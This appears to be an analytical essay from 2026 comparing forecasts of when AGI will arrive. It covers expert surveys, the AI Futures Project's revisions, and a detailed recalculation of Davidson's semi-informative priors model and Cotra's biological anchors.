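In January 2026, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours finished recording an explanation of why people had become more pessimistic, but they had begun to change their minds again by the time he published it. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) attributes this second shift mainly to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which programmers found could work on a substantial project unsupervised. In October 2025, the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and said that making them work would take another decade. Two months later, he compared them to a powerful alien tool that was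 transforming his profession.

As far as Wiblin could tell, nobody had solved continual learning or the other supposed obstacles. More computation and training had simply made errors rarer, and small changes in reliability matter a great deal in long tasks. Raising an agent's accuracy on each step from 99 to 99.9 percent raises its chance of completing a hundred steps without an error from 37 to 90 percent.

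One of the main arguments for later dates also weakened. Redwood Research analysed METR's tasks and found that using AI to complete them still cost about 3 percent as much as human labour, even as the tasks grew longer. Models were thinking for longer mostly because people gave them bigger jobs, which would take a human longer too. So Wiblin withdrew much of his earlier argument about thinking time, though he noted that the finding came from one analysis of one benchmark.

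He gave four other reasons for expecting AGI sooner. Useful agents had arrived about a year earlier than he expected, and revenue was growing faster than almost anyone had predicted. Anthropic reported that AI was speeding up its research, and its Mythos model was about three months ahead of the trend. In July, he estimated that all this had moved his forecast about a year earlier. He considered full automation of AI research imaginable in 2027 and plausible in 2028.

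AI Futures Project had more specific reasons for its April update. Its forecasts depended on how quickly METR's time horizon was doubling. After new data came in, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo had also thought that AI would need an 80 percent time horizon of three years before a company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. After seeing Claude Opus 4.6, he lowered that requirement to one year. His median date for the milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

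The second change shows how much judgement these forecasts involve. Kokotajlo cut the requirement from three years to one because the model seemed impressive. With a doubling time of four months, that removes about 1.6 doublings and makes the forecast date a little over six months earlier.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher then working for the US government, wrote in March that AI progress was around the 90th percentile of what he had expected in 2021. He thought existing trends were consistent with AI transforming the world within one to four years. Part of his argument was that earlier models had failed at enough measurable things to show that transformative AI was not imminent, and that such indicators no longer existed.

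### The forecasts of November 2026

The largest revision came on 10 November. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo had given even odds that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029, and his co-authors had expected it later. A commenter on an AI Futures Project post noted that his probability of AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks by the end of 2027 had fallen from 25 to 23 percent. In November, the group gave a probability of 35 to 65 percent for the same milestone by the same date.

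According to Lifland and colleagues, the biggest reason was a report by METR. METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. The forecasters took this to mean that AI alone was multiplying the pace by about 1.7 (roughly 2^0.8). In August, Kokotajlo had forecast a less than 4 percent chance of such a speed-up by November.

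Speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7 would take more than making every employee 1.7 times as productive, because research needs computing power as well as labour.

Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive. One depends on "research taste", or skill at choosing which experiments to run.

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
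| Research taste keeps improving at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| The speed-up reported by staff keeps growing exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Automation of Anthropic's research tasks follows its recent trend | late 2027 |
| Each point on Epoch AI's index adds more speed-up than the last | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of AI improving its own software | during 2027 |
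| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |

The full model gives a later date if the runs must also match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, because such a small speed-up implies slower growth. Davidson, who wrote the 2021 report, also created the fifth method. His newer model starts from what AI can already do, which the recluse was not allowed to know, and assumes that better software can keep accelerating progress without more chips.

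The agreement between the methods is less reassuring than it looks because most of them rely on estimates of how much AI is speeding up work, often at the same company, and several extrapolate a trend from a short period. METR would not have been surprised by any overall acceleration from 1.3 to 3. If AI is responsible for the same share of it, AI's contribution could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 2.4, and 1.2 is no more than the forecasters assumed for May. They acknowledged that their modelling might contain errors but thought these were very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions.

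Other forecasters also gave early dates that month. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. The article links the new forecasts to AI speeding up research, which could become a runaway loop. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a provisional 65 percent chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). He uses the term for AI that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, a lower standard than beating top experts.

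### LEAP's panel

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panel about AGI. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the job's useful non-physical tasks. A system can cost up to five times as much to run as the human labour and still qualify. Panelists estimated the probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. They then gave the year in which they would expect that agreement, assuming it happens.

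The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave an 80 percent chance of AGI before 2100. If AGI arrives by then, the median expert put the chance at 25 percent by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, but their median date was slightly earlier, at 2047. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had expected AGI later than experts did.

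These dates apply only if AGI arrives this century, so they sound earlier than they are. The overall chance by 2039 is 25 percent of 80 percent, or 20 percent. The overall chance reaches 50 percent when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 percent, which is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065. The experts' overall median is therefore about 2057. (This is only approximate, because the median expert on one question need not be the median expert on the other.)

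LEAP had also asked some of the same people in 2025 how large an effect AI would have by 2040, using a scale devised by Nate Silver on which credit cards score 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most people's answers changed by less than one point, and their views shifted much less than those at AI Futures Project.

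Another LEAP result seems hard to reconcile with the panel's AGI dates. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in 2025 that the average expert gave a 23 percent chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any software engineer and develops cures for cancer by itself. The median expert later gave a lower probability of AGI by 2039. A few very high answers may have pulled the average above the median, which would explain some of the difference. A reader also objected that the institute had misreported the result, because experts were asked how many panelists would later agree that the scenario had happened. On that reading, 23 percent is not simply the probability of the scenario. The AGI question also depends on agreement among panelists, but it specifies that a majority must agree.

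### The chance of AGI by 2036

The table converts each forecast to a probability of AGI by 2036. Where possible, it interpolates linearly between the stated dates, starting from zero in the year of the survey. Where a forecast gives only a date before 2036, the table shows its probability as a minimum.

| Source | Date | What has to arrive | Stated forecast | Conversion | By 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
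| Grace and colleagues, tasks | October 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 | 10 + 9/20 × 40 | about 28% |
| Grace and colleagues, occupations | October 2023 | Every occupation automatable | 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 | 13/14 × 10 | about 9% |
| AI Digest survey | around January 2025 | AI better than humans at every cognitive task | median 2030 | median already passed | over 50% |
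| Metaculus | early 2026 | Turing test, expertise and robotics | median November 2033 | median already passed | over 50% |
| LEAP experts | April to May 2026 | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals | 80% by 2100; if so, 25% by 2039 | 0.8 × 10/13 × 25 | about 15% |
| LEAP superforecasters | April to May 2026 | The same | 80% by 2100; if so, 50% by 2047 | 0.8 × 10/21 × 50 | about 19% |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | minimum | at least 35–65% |
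| Sentinel | November 2026 | Superhuman AI | about 2028 | if this is a median | over 50% |
| Legg | November 2026 | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 | minimum | at least 65% |

The straight lines may overstate the LEAP figures, because many forecasters expect AGI to be less likely in the next few years than in the 2030s. The Metaculus median predates most of the events of 2026.

The LEAP experts' 15 percent is within Davidson's range of 1 to 18 percent, but his range covered sixteen years and their forecast covers about ten. When he assumed no AGI by the end of 2025, his central estimate for 2036 fell from 8 to 4.6 percent. If the top of his range fell by the same proportion, it would be about 10 percent. Even the LEAP experts therefore expect AGI considerably sooner than his method would suggest today.

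### Why the forecasts differ

Some of these rows depend heavily on definitions. The same survey of researchers gives 28 percent for tasks and 9 percent for occupations. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such wording effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys.

Differences in definition cannot explain most of the gap between the LEAP and AI Futures Project forecasts. A system that beats top experts at virtually all tasks would almost certainly meet LEAP's standard for performance, which requires only better work than a 90th-percentile professional. It might still fail to count if it were too expensive, if a company kept it for internal use, or if panelists were slow to agree that it existed. These conditions could plausibly delay LEAP's milestone by a few years but hardly by decades, especially as the system could help produce and sell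 a cheaper version of itself.

The November forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI substantially, whereas LEAP's panelists had to allow for regulation and war. Someone who agreed with Lifland and colleagues about the technology but saw a 50 percent chance of an effective slowdown might give only 17 to 33 percent before 2028, still far more than LEAP's experts gave.

The timing of the surveys explains only part of the disagreement. LEAP's panelists answered before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and before METR's report on Anthropic, so some would presumably give earlier dates now. But when LEAP's survey began in April 2026, Kokotajlo's median was about mid-2029 and Lifland's about mid-2033, both more than twenty years earlier than the experts' overall median.

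The choice of respondents matters more. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on forecasting it, and in 2021 Lifland gave this as his reason for distrusting early dates. The AI Digest's respondents were mostly enthusiasts, so their median of 2030 is weak evidence of what AI experts in general expect. LEAP guards against this bias by recruiting more broadly, but some of its panelists may know much less about the latest models than people who study them full-time.

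The remaining disagreement is about how far to trust recent trends. LEAP's panelists have repeatedly underestimated progress on benchmarks and should adjust for that. The AI Futures Project's members respond much more strongly to new evidence, and some of their changes look excessive in hindsight. Between January 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median about three and a half years later, then reversed most of that within ten months. His median before these revisions was 2027, and that estimate may prove more accurate than the revised ones.

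### Arguments for later dates

The newsletter Second Thoughts criticised AI Futures Project for saying that events were moving about 65 percent as fast as in *AI 2027*. That figure mainly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. The scenario depends on AI speeding up research, and the project's own estimate of that speed-up was only 17 percent of what it had predicted. A reply pointed out that AI companies' revenue, a better sign of usefulness, had since overtaken the scenario's forecast.

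By November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that the AI-driven speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. If both estimates are right, AI's contribution to research grew very quickly within a year. Perhaps, though, nobody can measure that contribution well yet.

In July, Wiblin still considered the mid-2030s a realistic date, partly because nobody knows which skills AI needs to improve itself without people. Programming is only part of the work at an AI company, and its share of employees' time shrinks as AI takes over more of it. AI may also need the insight of the very best researchers, or very large numbers of fast but mediocre researchers may be enough.

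He also suspected that current training might never produce some essential abilities, such as learning from few examples or having original ideas. The mathematical results of the following months are evidence against his doubt about original ideas. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had correctly forecast such progress in July 2025. According to Todd, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI, dismissed that forecast as "pure fantasy".

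Evidence from messy, practical work gives the sceptics more support. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let one manage a café in Stockholm. The agent hired two baristas and arranged electricity, but it also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no way to cook them. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months, though many cafés run by humans fail too. On AA-Briefcase, a test of month-long office projects, the best model in July met every requirement in only about 3 percent of cases.

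Repeated attempts may not solve this problem. Wiblin cites a rule of thumb from METR about tasks on which a model succeeds half the time overall. The model completes about a third of them on every attempt, completes another third on some attempts, and never completes the rest. An employer can rerun the model on the middle third but still needs a person for the last. If that last third shrinks slowly outside software, it is easier to understand why Ege Erdil thinks AGI is decades away despite rapid progress on benchmarks.

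Limited computing power could also slow progress after AI has automated AI research, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Wiblin thought nobody knew whether a company that replaced its whole staff with AI would progress only twice as fast, or ten or twenty times as fast. Tadepalli's argument for a slower transition to superintelligence similarly depends on whether automated research can overcome the shortage of data in other fields.

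A final argument is that if AGI has not arrived by about 2032, its chance of arriving in any given year may fall, as it does after 2036 in Davidson's model. AI companies have grown partly by taking chips, electricity and engineers from other uses. 80,000 Hours expects that by about 2032 there will be little left to take, and that training one model at a larger scale could cost a trillion dollars or more. Growth would then depend on how quickly the world can build new chip factories.

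## Which inputs to the 8 percent estimate did worst

Davidson's least accurate assumption so far is about the cost of training an AI system. In his cautious case, the most expensive training run by 2036 would cost $100 million, but a run in 2025 already cost nearly five times as much. Yet even an implausibly high figure for 2036 would have raised the 8 percent estimate by only about three percentage points. The estimate depends much more on the assumed chance of AGI in the first year of research, which nobody can check against data, and on the decision to ignore what AI systems can do.

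### Assumptions and outcomes so far

Davidson started from GPT-3, which cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020. Reaching $100 million by 2036 required a 22-fold increase in sixteen years. He knew this was a low forecast, because spending on the largest training runs had grown more than tenfold every two years between 2012 and 2018. At that pace, a 22-fold increase would have taken less than three years. His aggressive figure of $100 billion came from the high end of a tentative forecast by Cotra, and he thought companies would spend that much only if earlier systems had paid off. Davidson gave the cautious figure very slightly more weight than the aggressive one, and used $1 billion in the central case of his final mixture. (One of the report's two spending tables has the wrong heading. It reads "$100 million" but gives the results for $100 billion.)

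The 2025 run produced xAI's language model Grok 4. Epoch AI estimated its cost at $490 million by multiplying an estimated 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips by a rental price of about $2 an hour. A second method, which added electricity costs to the fall in value of purchased chips, gave the same figure. xAI's public statements about the training were vague, so the true cost could be quite different, but it would have to be about a fifth of the estimate for the cautious assumption to hold. *The price of the frontier* (Poleg), which charts Epoch AI's data up to July 2026, also puts the most expensive known run in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023.

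The largest training runs may soon cost more than the central figure of $1 billion. Epoch AI found that the cost of final training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and calculated that the largest would pass $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continued. The hardware for such a run already exists. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, has as much computing power as 1.5 million H100s. The whole data centre could repeat Grok 4's training in about a week, and using it for a hundred days would cost around $7 billion at the same rental price.

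Even a training cost of $100 billion no longer looks extravagant. Starting from Grok 4, costs would reach that level in about 2029 at the faster growth rate given in *Trends in AI*, 3.5-fold a year, and in about 2031 at the slower rate. Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The company expects to incur commitments of about $448 billion before the end of 2030, according to *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

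But these sums cover much more than one training run, including the computation used to answer customers' requests. Denain and Wu point out that before the final run, companies also pay for experiments, synthetic data and models they never release. A company could therefore spend $100 billion a year on computation without any single run costing nearly that much. The spending also depends on investors' patience, since Anthropic lost $23.3 billion in that quarter.

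Computation per dollar has grown somewhat faster than Davidson assumed, which was a hundredfold increase over sixteen years, or 33 percent a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives 49 percent a year since 2023, after inflation, which would amount to nearly 600-fold over sixteen years. Three years is a short record, though, and performance per dollar was almost flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as companies switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The two training runs suggest an even larger gain. Grok 4 got about 16 times as many operations per dollar as GPT-3, while Davidson's assumption implies about four times as many after five years. The two cost estimates come from different sources, however, so some of that difference may be due to how they were made.

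Higher spending and cheaper chips together increase the compute used to train the largest system. In the cautious case, training compute would grow 2,200-fold between 2020 and 2036. Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or 1,700 times as many as GPT-3. Most of the growth that the cautious case spread over sixteen years therefore happened in five. Epoch AI's trend for leading language models is steeper, at fivefold a year, or about 10,000-fold since 2020. The two figures differ partly because Grok 4 is more than a year old.

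Davidson's assumption about growth in the number of AI researchers is harder to check. Some of his sources counted researchers at a particular time, but none gave a growth rate directly, so he used the number of peer-reviewed papers, which had grown by 11.4 percent a year over two decades. Other indicators, such as conference attendance, grew by between 3 and 21 percent a year. The number of papers may also have become a worse indicator, because companies that keep their results secret can hire researchers without publishing more papers.

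It is also no longer clear who counts as a researcher. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists one estimate that AI chips shipped through 2027 could have enough memory to run between 33 million and 171 million copies of a leading model at once. If even a small share of them did useful AI research, the research workforce would grow far faster than 11 percent a year. But the recluse in Davidson's thought experiment couldn't count these copies without learning what AI can do, which the rules forbid.

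The last measurable assumption is the exchange rate between research and computation. Davidson took one doubling of total research to be worth about five doublings of training compute, because algorithms for the ImageNet test had become about 1.7 times as efficient each year. Progress has probably been faster for language models. Epoch AI reports that the cost of running one at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Cheaper chips account for some of this, and running a model is not the same as training one, so these figures can't replace the ImageNet result. They do suggest that 1.7 is too low. (Cotra's model also assumed slower algorithmic progress than later research found.)

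Faster algorithmic progress would lower Davidson's estimate, even though better algorithms should bring AGI closer. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year while total research grew by 11 percent, one doubling of research would be worth about ten doublings of computation instead of five, so a given increase in computation would count for half as much. With an exchange rate of ten, the probability of AGI by 2036 falls from 7.0 to 4.4 percent in the cautious spending case and from 13 to 8.1 percent in the aggressive one. This happens because Davidson used the ImageNet result only to decide how much extra computation is worth, and never added the gains in efficiency to the computation itself.

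| Input | Davidson's assumption | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $100 million, $1 billion or $100 billion by 2036 | about $490 million in 2025 |
| Growth in that cost | 1.2-, 1.4- or 1.9-fold a year | 2.4- to 3.5-fold a year |
| Computation per dollar | 1.33-fold a year | 1.49-fold a year since 2023 |
| Largest training compute, compared with GPT-3 | 2,200, 22,000 or 2.2 million times as much by 2036 | about 1,700 times as much in 2025 |
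| Number of AI researchers | 11 percent more each year | unclear |
| Doublings of computation worth one doubling of research | 5 | unclear, probably more |

The growth rates in the second row are averages over sixteen years. Costs have so far grown faster than even the aggressive case requires, but their growth could slow later and still leave them near one of Davidson's figures. Epoch AI found that training compute has grown since 2010 mostly because budgets rose and less because hardware improved, and budgets can't grow faster than the economy forever.

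### Rerunning the formula with more computation

The formula shows why such large errors matter so little. Davidson treated 4.3 percent growth in total research as one trial, and one doubling of research as worth five doublings of computation. One trial is therefore an increase in training compute by a factor of

e^(5 × ln 1.043) = e^0.21 = 1.23,

or 23 percent. (The shorter summary rounds this to 20 percent, with nearly the same results.) Each order of magnitude contains ln 10 / 0.21, or about 11, trials. Training compute grew by 17.7 orders of magnitude between 1956 and GPT-3, which makes N = 193 failures. With m = 300, the chance of AGI within the next k trials is

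k / (193 + 300 + k − 1) = k / (492 + k).

The table shows this formula's results for different amounts of growth in training compute between 2020 and 2036. These are new calculations, but the rows for $100 million and $100 billion nearly match the 7 and 13 percent that Davidson published.

| Growth by 2036, in orders of magnitude | What it would take | Further trials | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
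| 3.3 | a $100 million run, chips 100 times cheaper | 37 | 6.9% |
| 4.3 | a $1 billion run, chips 100 times cheaper | 47 | 8.8% |
| 6.3 | a $100 billion run, chips 100 times cheaper | 69 | 12% |
| 9 | a run of about $8 trillion, chips improving at their recent pace | 98 | 17% |
| 11.2 | fivefold growth every year | 122 | 20% |
| 45 | far more computation than evolution used | 492 | 50% |

The training run in the row for nine orders of magnitude is already hard to imagine. It would cost about eight times as much as all annual capital spending on AI, which Epoch AI puts at close to $1 trillion. With fivefold growth every year until 2036, a single run would cost more than a quadrillion dollars, which is more than the world produces in a year. An even chance of AGI would require 45 orders of magnitude, which is over 10²⁷ times as much computation as Cotra attributed to the whole evolution of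 nervous systems.

Ten times as much computation adds only 11 trials, while the denominator starts at 492, so it raises the probability by about two percentage points at first and by less later. Davidson's low and high spending assumptions differ by a factor of a thousand, but their results differ by less than a factor of two.

The effect on the overall estimate is smaller still, because versions that count computation carry only 30 percent of the starting weight. Half of that weight goes to the evolution benchmark, which responds more strongly to computation, giving 16 percent with a $1 billion run and 29 percent with nine orders of magnitude. If the other half goes to the exchange-rate version, the central case comes to 7.2 percent, close to Davidson's 7.5. Replacing his spending assumption with nine orders of magnitude raises this to between 10 and 11 percent. So if Davidson had assumed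 in 2021 that training runs would use almost 50,000 times as much computation as in his central case, his method would still have produced an estimate well within his published range of 1 to 18 percent.

Raising the first-trial probability, which reflects how hard AGI looked in 1956, from 1/300 to 1/100 lifts the reconstructed estimate from 7.2 to about 10 percent, with computation unchanged. In this model, a 50,000-fold error in forecasting computation has about the same effect. Davidson thought a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three on the first-trial probability.

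Errors in the number of researchers would also have to be enormous to change the estimate much. If the field grew by 21 percent a year, the highest figure in Davidson's sources, the version that counts researchers would give 11 percent instead of 8. For the estimate to reach 25 percent, total research would have to grow by 50 percent a year from 2020 to 2036, or about 650-fold. Hiring people could not produce that much growth, though millions of AI systems doing research might.

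### The estimate after six more years without AGI

While AI has improved, the recluse's estimate has gone down. In the version that counts calendar years, N will be 70 at the end of 2026 if nobody has built AGI by then, and ten trials will remain before the end of 2036. The formula gives

10 / (70 + 300 + 9) = 10/379,

or 2.6 percent, compared with 4.2 percent as seen from the end of 2020. Nearly all of the fall comes from having ten chances left instead of sixteen. The six extra failures hardly matter, since without them the result would be 2.7 percent. The version that counts researchers falls from 8 to 5 percent over the same period.

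Fast growth in computation doesn't prevent this fall, because the extra chances it gives AGI to appear count as failures once they pass without success. The 10,000-fold growth that Epoch AI reports since 2020 adds 44 failed trials to the exchange-rate version. The estimate for the remaining decade depends on how much further computation can grow. If the largest run in 2036 costs $100 billion and chips keep improving at their recent pace, about three more orders of magnitude remain, and the exchange-rate version gives 6 percent.

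Applying Davidson's formula to the full central case, with these updated figures for computation, gives about a 4.5 percent chance of AGI by 2036 as seen from the end of 2026. That is close to the 4.6 percent he got by assuming no AGI by the end of 2025 and changing nothing else. Correcting the assumptions that turned out worst therefore does not bring his method closer to current forecasts. The result is less than a third of the 15 percent implied by the median answers of LEAP's experts, who are far more cautious than AI Futures Project.

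### Inputs that nobody can measure

The first-trial probability, chosen largely by intuition, is the main reason the framework can give very low numbers. The calendar-year version gives 0.5 percent by 2036 with a first-trial probability of 1/3000, the lowest value Davidson thought he could defend, and 12 percent with 1/50, the highest.

But the first-trial probability can't produce a very high estimate by itself. Even Laplace's value of 1/2 gives only 20 percent, because the 64 failures since 1956 then dominate the calculation. Counting researchers leads to the same ceiling, since faster growth multiplies both past failures and future chances. The ceiling is higher for computation, but still only 26 percent with a $100 billion run.

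The reference classes affect the result only through the first-trial probability, so they can't raise it above these ceilings either. Davidson's upper limit of 1/100, for example, comes partly from counting just two technologies that transformed work and society. He noted that if n such developments have occurred, the annual chance of another in 1957 was between n/260 and n/80. Counting ten, perhaps including electricity and the computer, would give an upper limit as high as 1/8. Even if the first-trial probability of AGI were 1/8, the chance of AGI by 2036 would be only 18 percent, about double Davidson's overall estimate.

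A late start date excludes past failures and so removes the ceiling they put on the estimate, but this makes much difference only if the first-trial probability is already high. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, Davidson's central estimate rose by only about a tenth of a percentage point when he moved the start date to 2000 for calendar years and researchers. With 1/100 and aggressive growth forecasts, the same start date gives 12 percent for calendar years, 25 percent for researchers and 28 percent for computation.

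For an even chance of AGI in sixteen yearly trials, N and m must add up to 17. A 1956 start date makes this impossible because N alone is 64. But if a forecaster starts counting in 2012, when spending on large training runs began to rise rapidly, there are only eight failures from 2013 to 2020. A first-trial probability of 1/9 then gives 50 percent by 2036. This forecaster would be assuming that AI research effectively started again in 2012 and had an 11 percent chance of success in its first year. The recluse had no reason to believe this, though someone who had followed the field might have.

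The weights on different ways of counting can also change the result a lot. Counting only calendar years gives 4 percent. Relying entirely on the even spread of probability between 10²¹ and 10⁴¹ operations gives 15 percent with cautious spending, 29 percent with aggressive spending, and about 40 percent with nine orders of magnitude of growth in computation. The even spread is the only one of Davidson's versions in which correcting the computation forecast could have brought the probability of AGI by 2036 close to 50 percent.

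The even spread responds so strongly because it assumes a likely end point. If AGI doesn't appear at 10²⁴ operations, its probability moves to the larger amounts that remain, so each further order of magnitude becomes more likely to succeed. But in the trial formula, every failure makes the next trial less likely to succeed. Davidson explained why his formula handles end points badly. If AGI can't happen below 10²⁰ operations and has a 90 percent chance of happening by 10⁴⁰, the formula gives more than a 50 percent chance by 10²³, near the start of the range, because its long tail leaves so little probability for the middle.

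The central case gave no weight to the even spread. Including it would have required confidence that evolution's total computation is roughly enough to produce AGI. A forecaster with that confidence would have reached a much higher estimate in 2021, even without knowing how fast computation was about to grow.

His other choices matter less. Reserving 10 percent of the starting weight for the possibility that AGI is impossible lowers the central estimate by about one percentage point. Using half an imaginary success instead of one lowers it from 7.3 to 6.6 percent.

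That leaves the rule that the recluse may not learn what AI systems can do. The framework allows one simple exception, the assumption that AGI won't arrive before a certain year, which always lowers the estimate for 2036. It has no corresponding setting for evidence that AI is closer to AGI than expected. A forecaster who wants to use such evidence has to take the 8 percent as a prior and update it separately.

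A probability of 8 percent means odds of 8 to 92. To raise the probability to 50 percent, new evidence must be about 11.5 times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. Four independent observations, each twice as likely if AGI arrives by then, would multiply the odds by 16 and raise the probability to 58 percent. Independence is hard to meet here because AI scores on different tests tend to rise together.

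Including evidence about capabilities would not have guaranteed a higher forecast at the time. In 2021, Davidson thought this evidence pointed the other way for the next few years. But unlike new figures for spending or chips, evidence about capabilities has no built-in limit on how far it can move the estimate.

### The inputs in order of importance

The table ranks the inputs by how much a plausible change to each could raise the probability of AGI by 2036. All rows except the first and last show results for a single version of the model, so the overall estimate would usually change less.

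| Rank | Input | Was it wrong? | Effect on the chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ignoring AI capabilities | a choice, not a forecast | no fixed limit |
| 2 | Late start date with a high first-trial probability | cannot be measured | 12% to 28% in Davidson's examples, 50% in an extreme case |
| 3 | Choice between ways of counting effort | cannot be measured | 4% to 29% |
| 4 | First-trial probability, including the reference classes | cannot be measured | 0.5% to 12%, with a ceiling of 20% |
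| 5 | Exchange rate between research and computation | probably too low | 4% to 13% with cautious spending |
| 6 | Spending on the largest training run | cautious figure far too low | 7% to 12% |
| 7 | Growth in researchers | unclear | 3% to 11% |
| 8 | Computation per dollar | somewhat too low | 12% to 14% with a $100 billion run |
| 9 | Weight on AGI being impossible, number of imaginary successes | cannot be measured | about one percentage point |

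In the summary that Open Philanthropy published, Davidson ranked the first-trial probability as the most important input, followed by the method of counting trials, the forecasts of research effort and the start date. His order makes sense for the whole range of results, because the first-trial probability alone can push the estimate below 1 percent. Epoch AI similarly considered the reference classes and the adjustments for researchers and computation the most important parts of the framework.

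If the inputs are ranked by how much they could have raised the estimate, the first-trial probability belongs lower than in Davidson's ranking and the start date belongs higher. The decision to ignore capabilities belongs first. Davidson's ranking omits it because it determined what evidence the model could use and was not a number in the model.

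## How the biological anchors forecast of 2020 fared

People who studied AI research in 2020 also gave dates that now seem late. Ajeya Cotra did most of the work on her biological anchors report for Open Philanthropy between May 2019 and July 2020, less than a year before Davidson's report came out. Her model used machine-learning research that Davidson's recluse could not see, yet its median date for transformative AI was 2052. Comparing the two forecasts helps to separate the effect of ignoring AI systems from the effect of beliefs common at the time.

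### The brain and evolution as measures of difficulty

Cotra defined transformative AI by its effect on the economy. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), a podcast interview, she said it would make growth ten times faster, so the economy would double every two and a half years instead of every 25. Software that met Davidson's definition of AGI might take years to have such an effect.

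Cotra's model compares the computation needed to train transformative AI with the computation a developer could afford in a given year. Nobody knew how much was needed, so Cotra took several guesses from biology and gave each a weight. Most of these guesses assume a neural network about as large as the human brain. The computation needed to train it then depends on how long it must act before it gets feedback. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback immediately, but one that learns to run a project may get it only after weeks, so each training example takes far more computation.

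| Anchor | Operations needed with 2020 methods (median) | Time for better algorithms to halve this |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 3.5 years |
| Brain-sized network, feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 3 years |
| Network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 3 years |
| Brain-sized network, feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 years |
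| Brain-sized network, feedback after weeks or years | 10³⁸ | 2 years |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2 years |

Cotra kept back 10 percent of the weight in case all of these were far too low.

She also had to guess how efficient the machine-learning methods of 2020 were compared with the brain. She estimated that they were about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient, give or take one, based partly on comparisons between other machines and their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines and kidneys, or solar panels and leaves. *Open Thread 422* reports an objection from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, that most of these comparisons had little to do with the algorithms of 2020 and would have given a similar answer 20 years earlier or later. If so, even this inside-view model used something like a reference class for one of its main inputs.

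Cotra estimated how much computation developers could afford by extrapolating spending and chip prices. She based her forecast of algorithmic progress mainly on the ImageNet result that Davidson also used, in which the computation needed halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can work directly on a narrow test but not on a system that nobody has trained. She wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other input.

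The resulting curve gives a probability of about 17 percent by 2036, slightly less than the 20 percent given by a straight line through Epoch AI's figures. Cotra's overall estimate at the time was close to the model's, at about 15 percent by 2036 and 50 percent by 2050.

### Cotra's revision of 2022

In August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release, Cotra raised her probability to 35 percent by 2036 and moved her median to about 2040 (*Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*).

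The most important was that she now expected transformative AI to require fewer capabilities. In 2020 she had imagined it would need to do almost everything that remote workers do, especially in science. She now thought automating most AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems would soon build AI that could automate the rest. If people needed ten years to develop an AI scientist, systems that made AI research ten times faster would cut this to one year. One reader objected that a shortage of computing power might keep the speed-up much smaller.

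Cotra had also expected that transformative AI would need to learn new skills as quickly as humans do, which seemed to require a very large amount of training compute. A system that mainly wrote code for AI research might not need to, so she gave more weight to the anchors that required less compute. She also added the possibility that scaling up a language model to roughly the size of a brain would be enough.

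Her other reasons had less effect. She expected commercial success to bring more money into research on chips and algorithms, an effect her trend lines had left out. Deep learning had continued to improve with scale, and some benchmark scores had risen faster than forecasters expected. She had also underestimated by a factor of nearly ten how much computation a dollar could buy in 2020.

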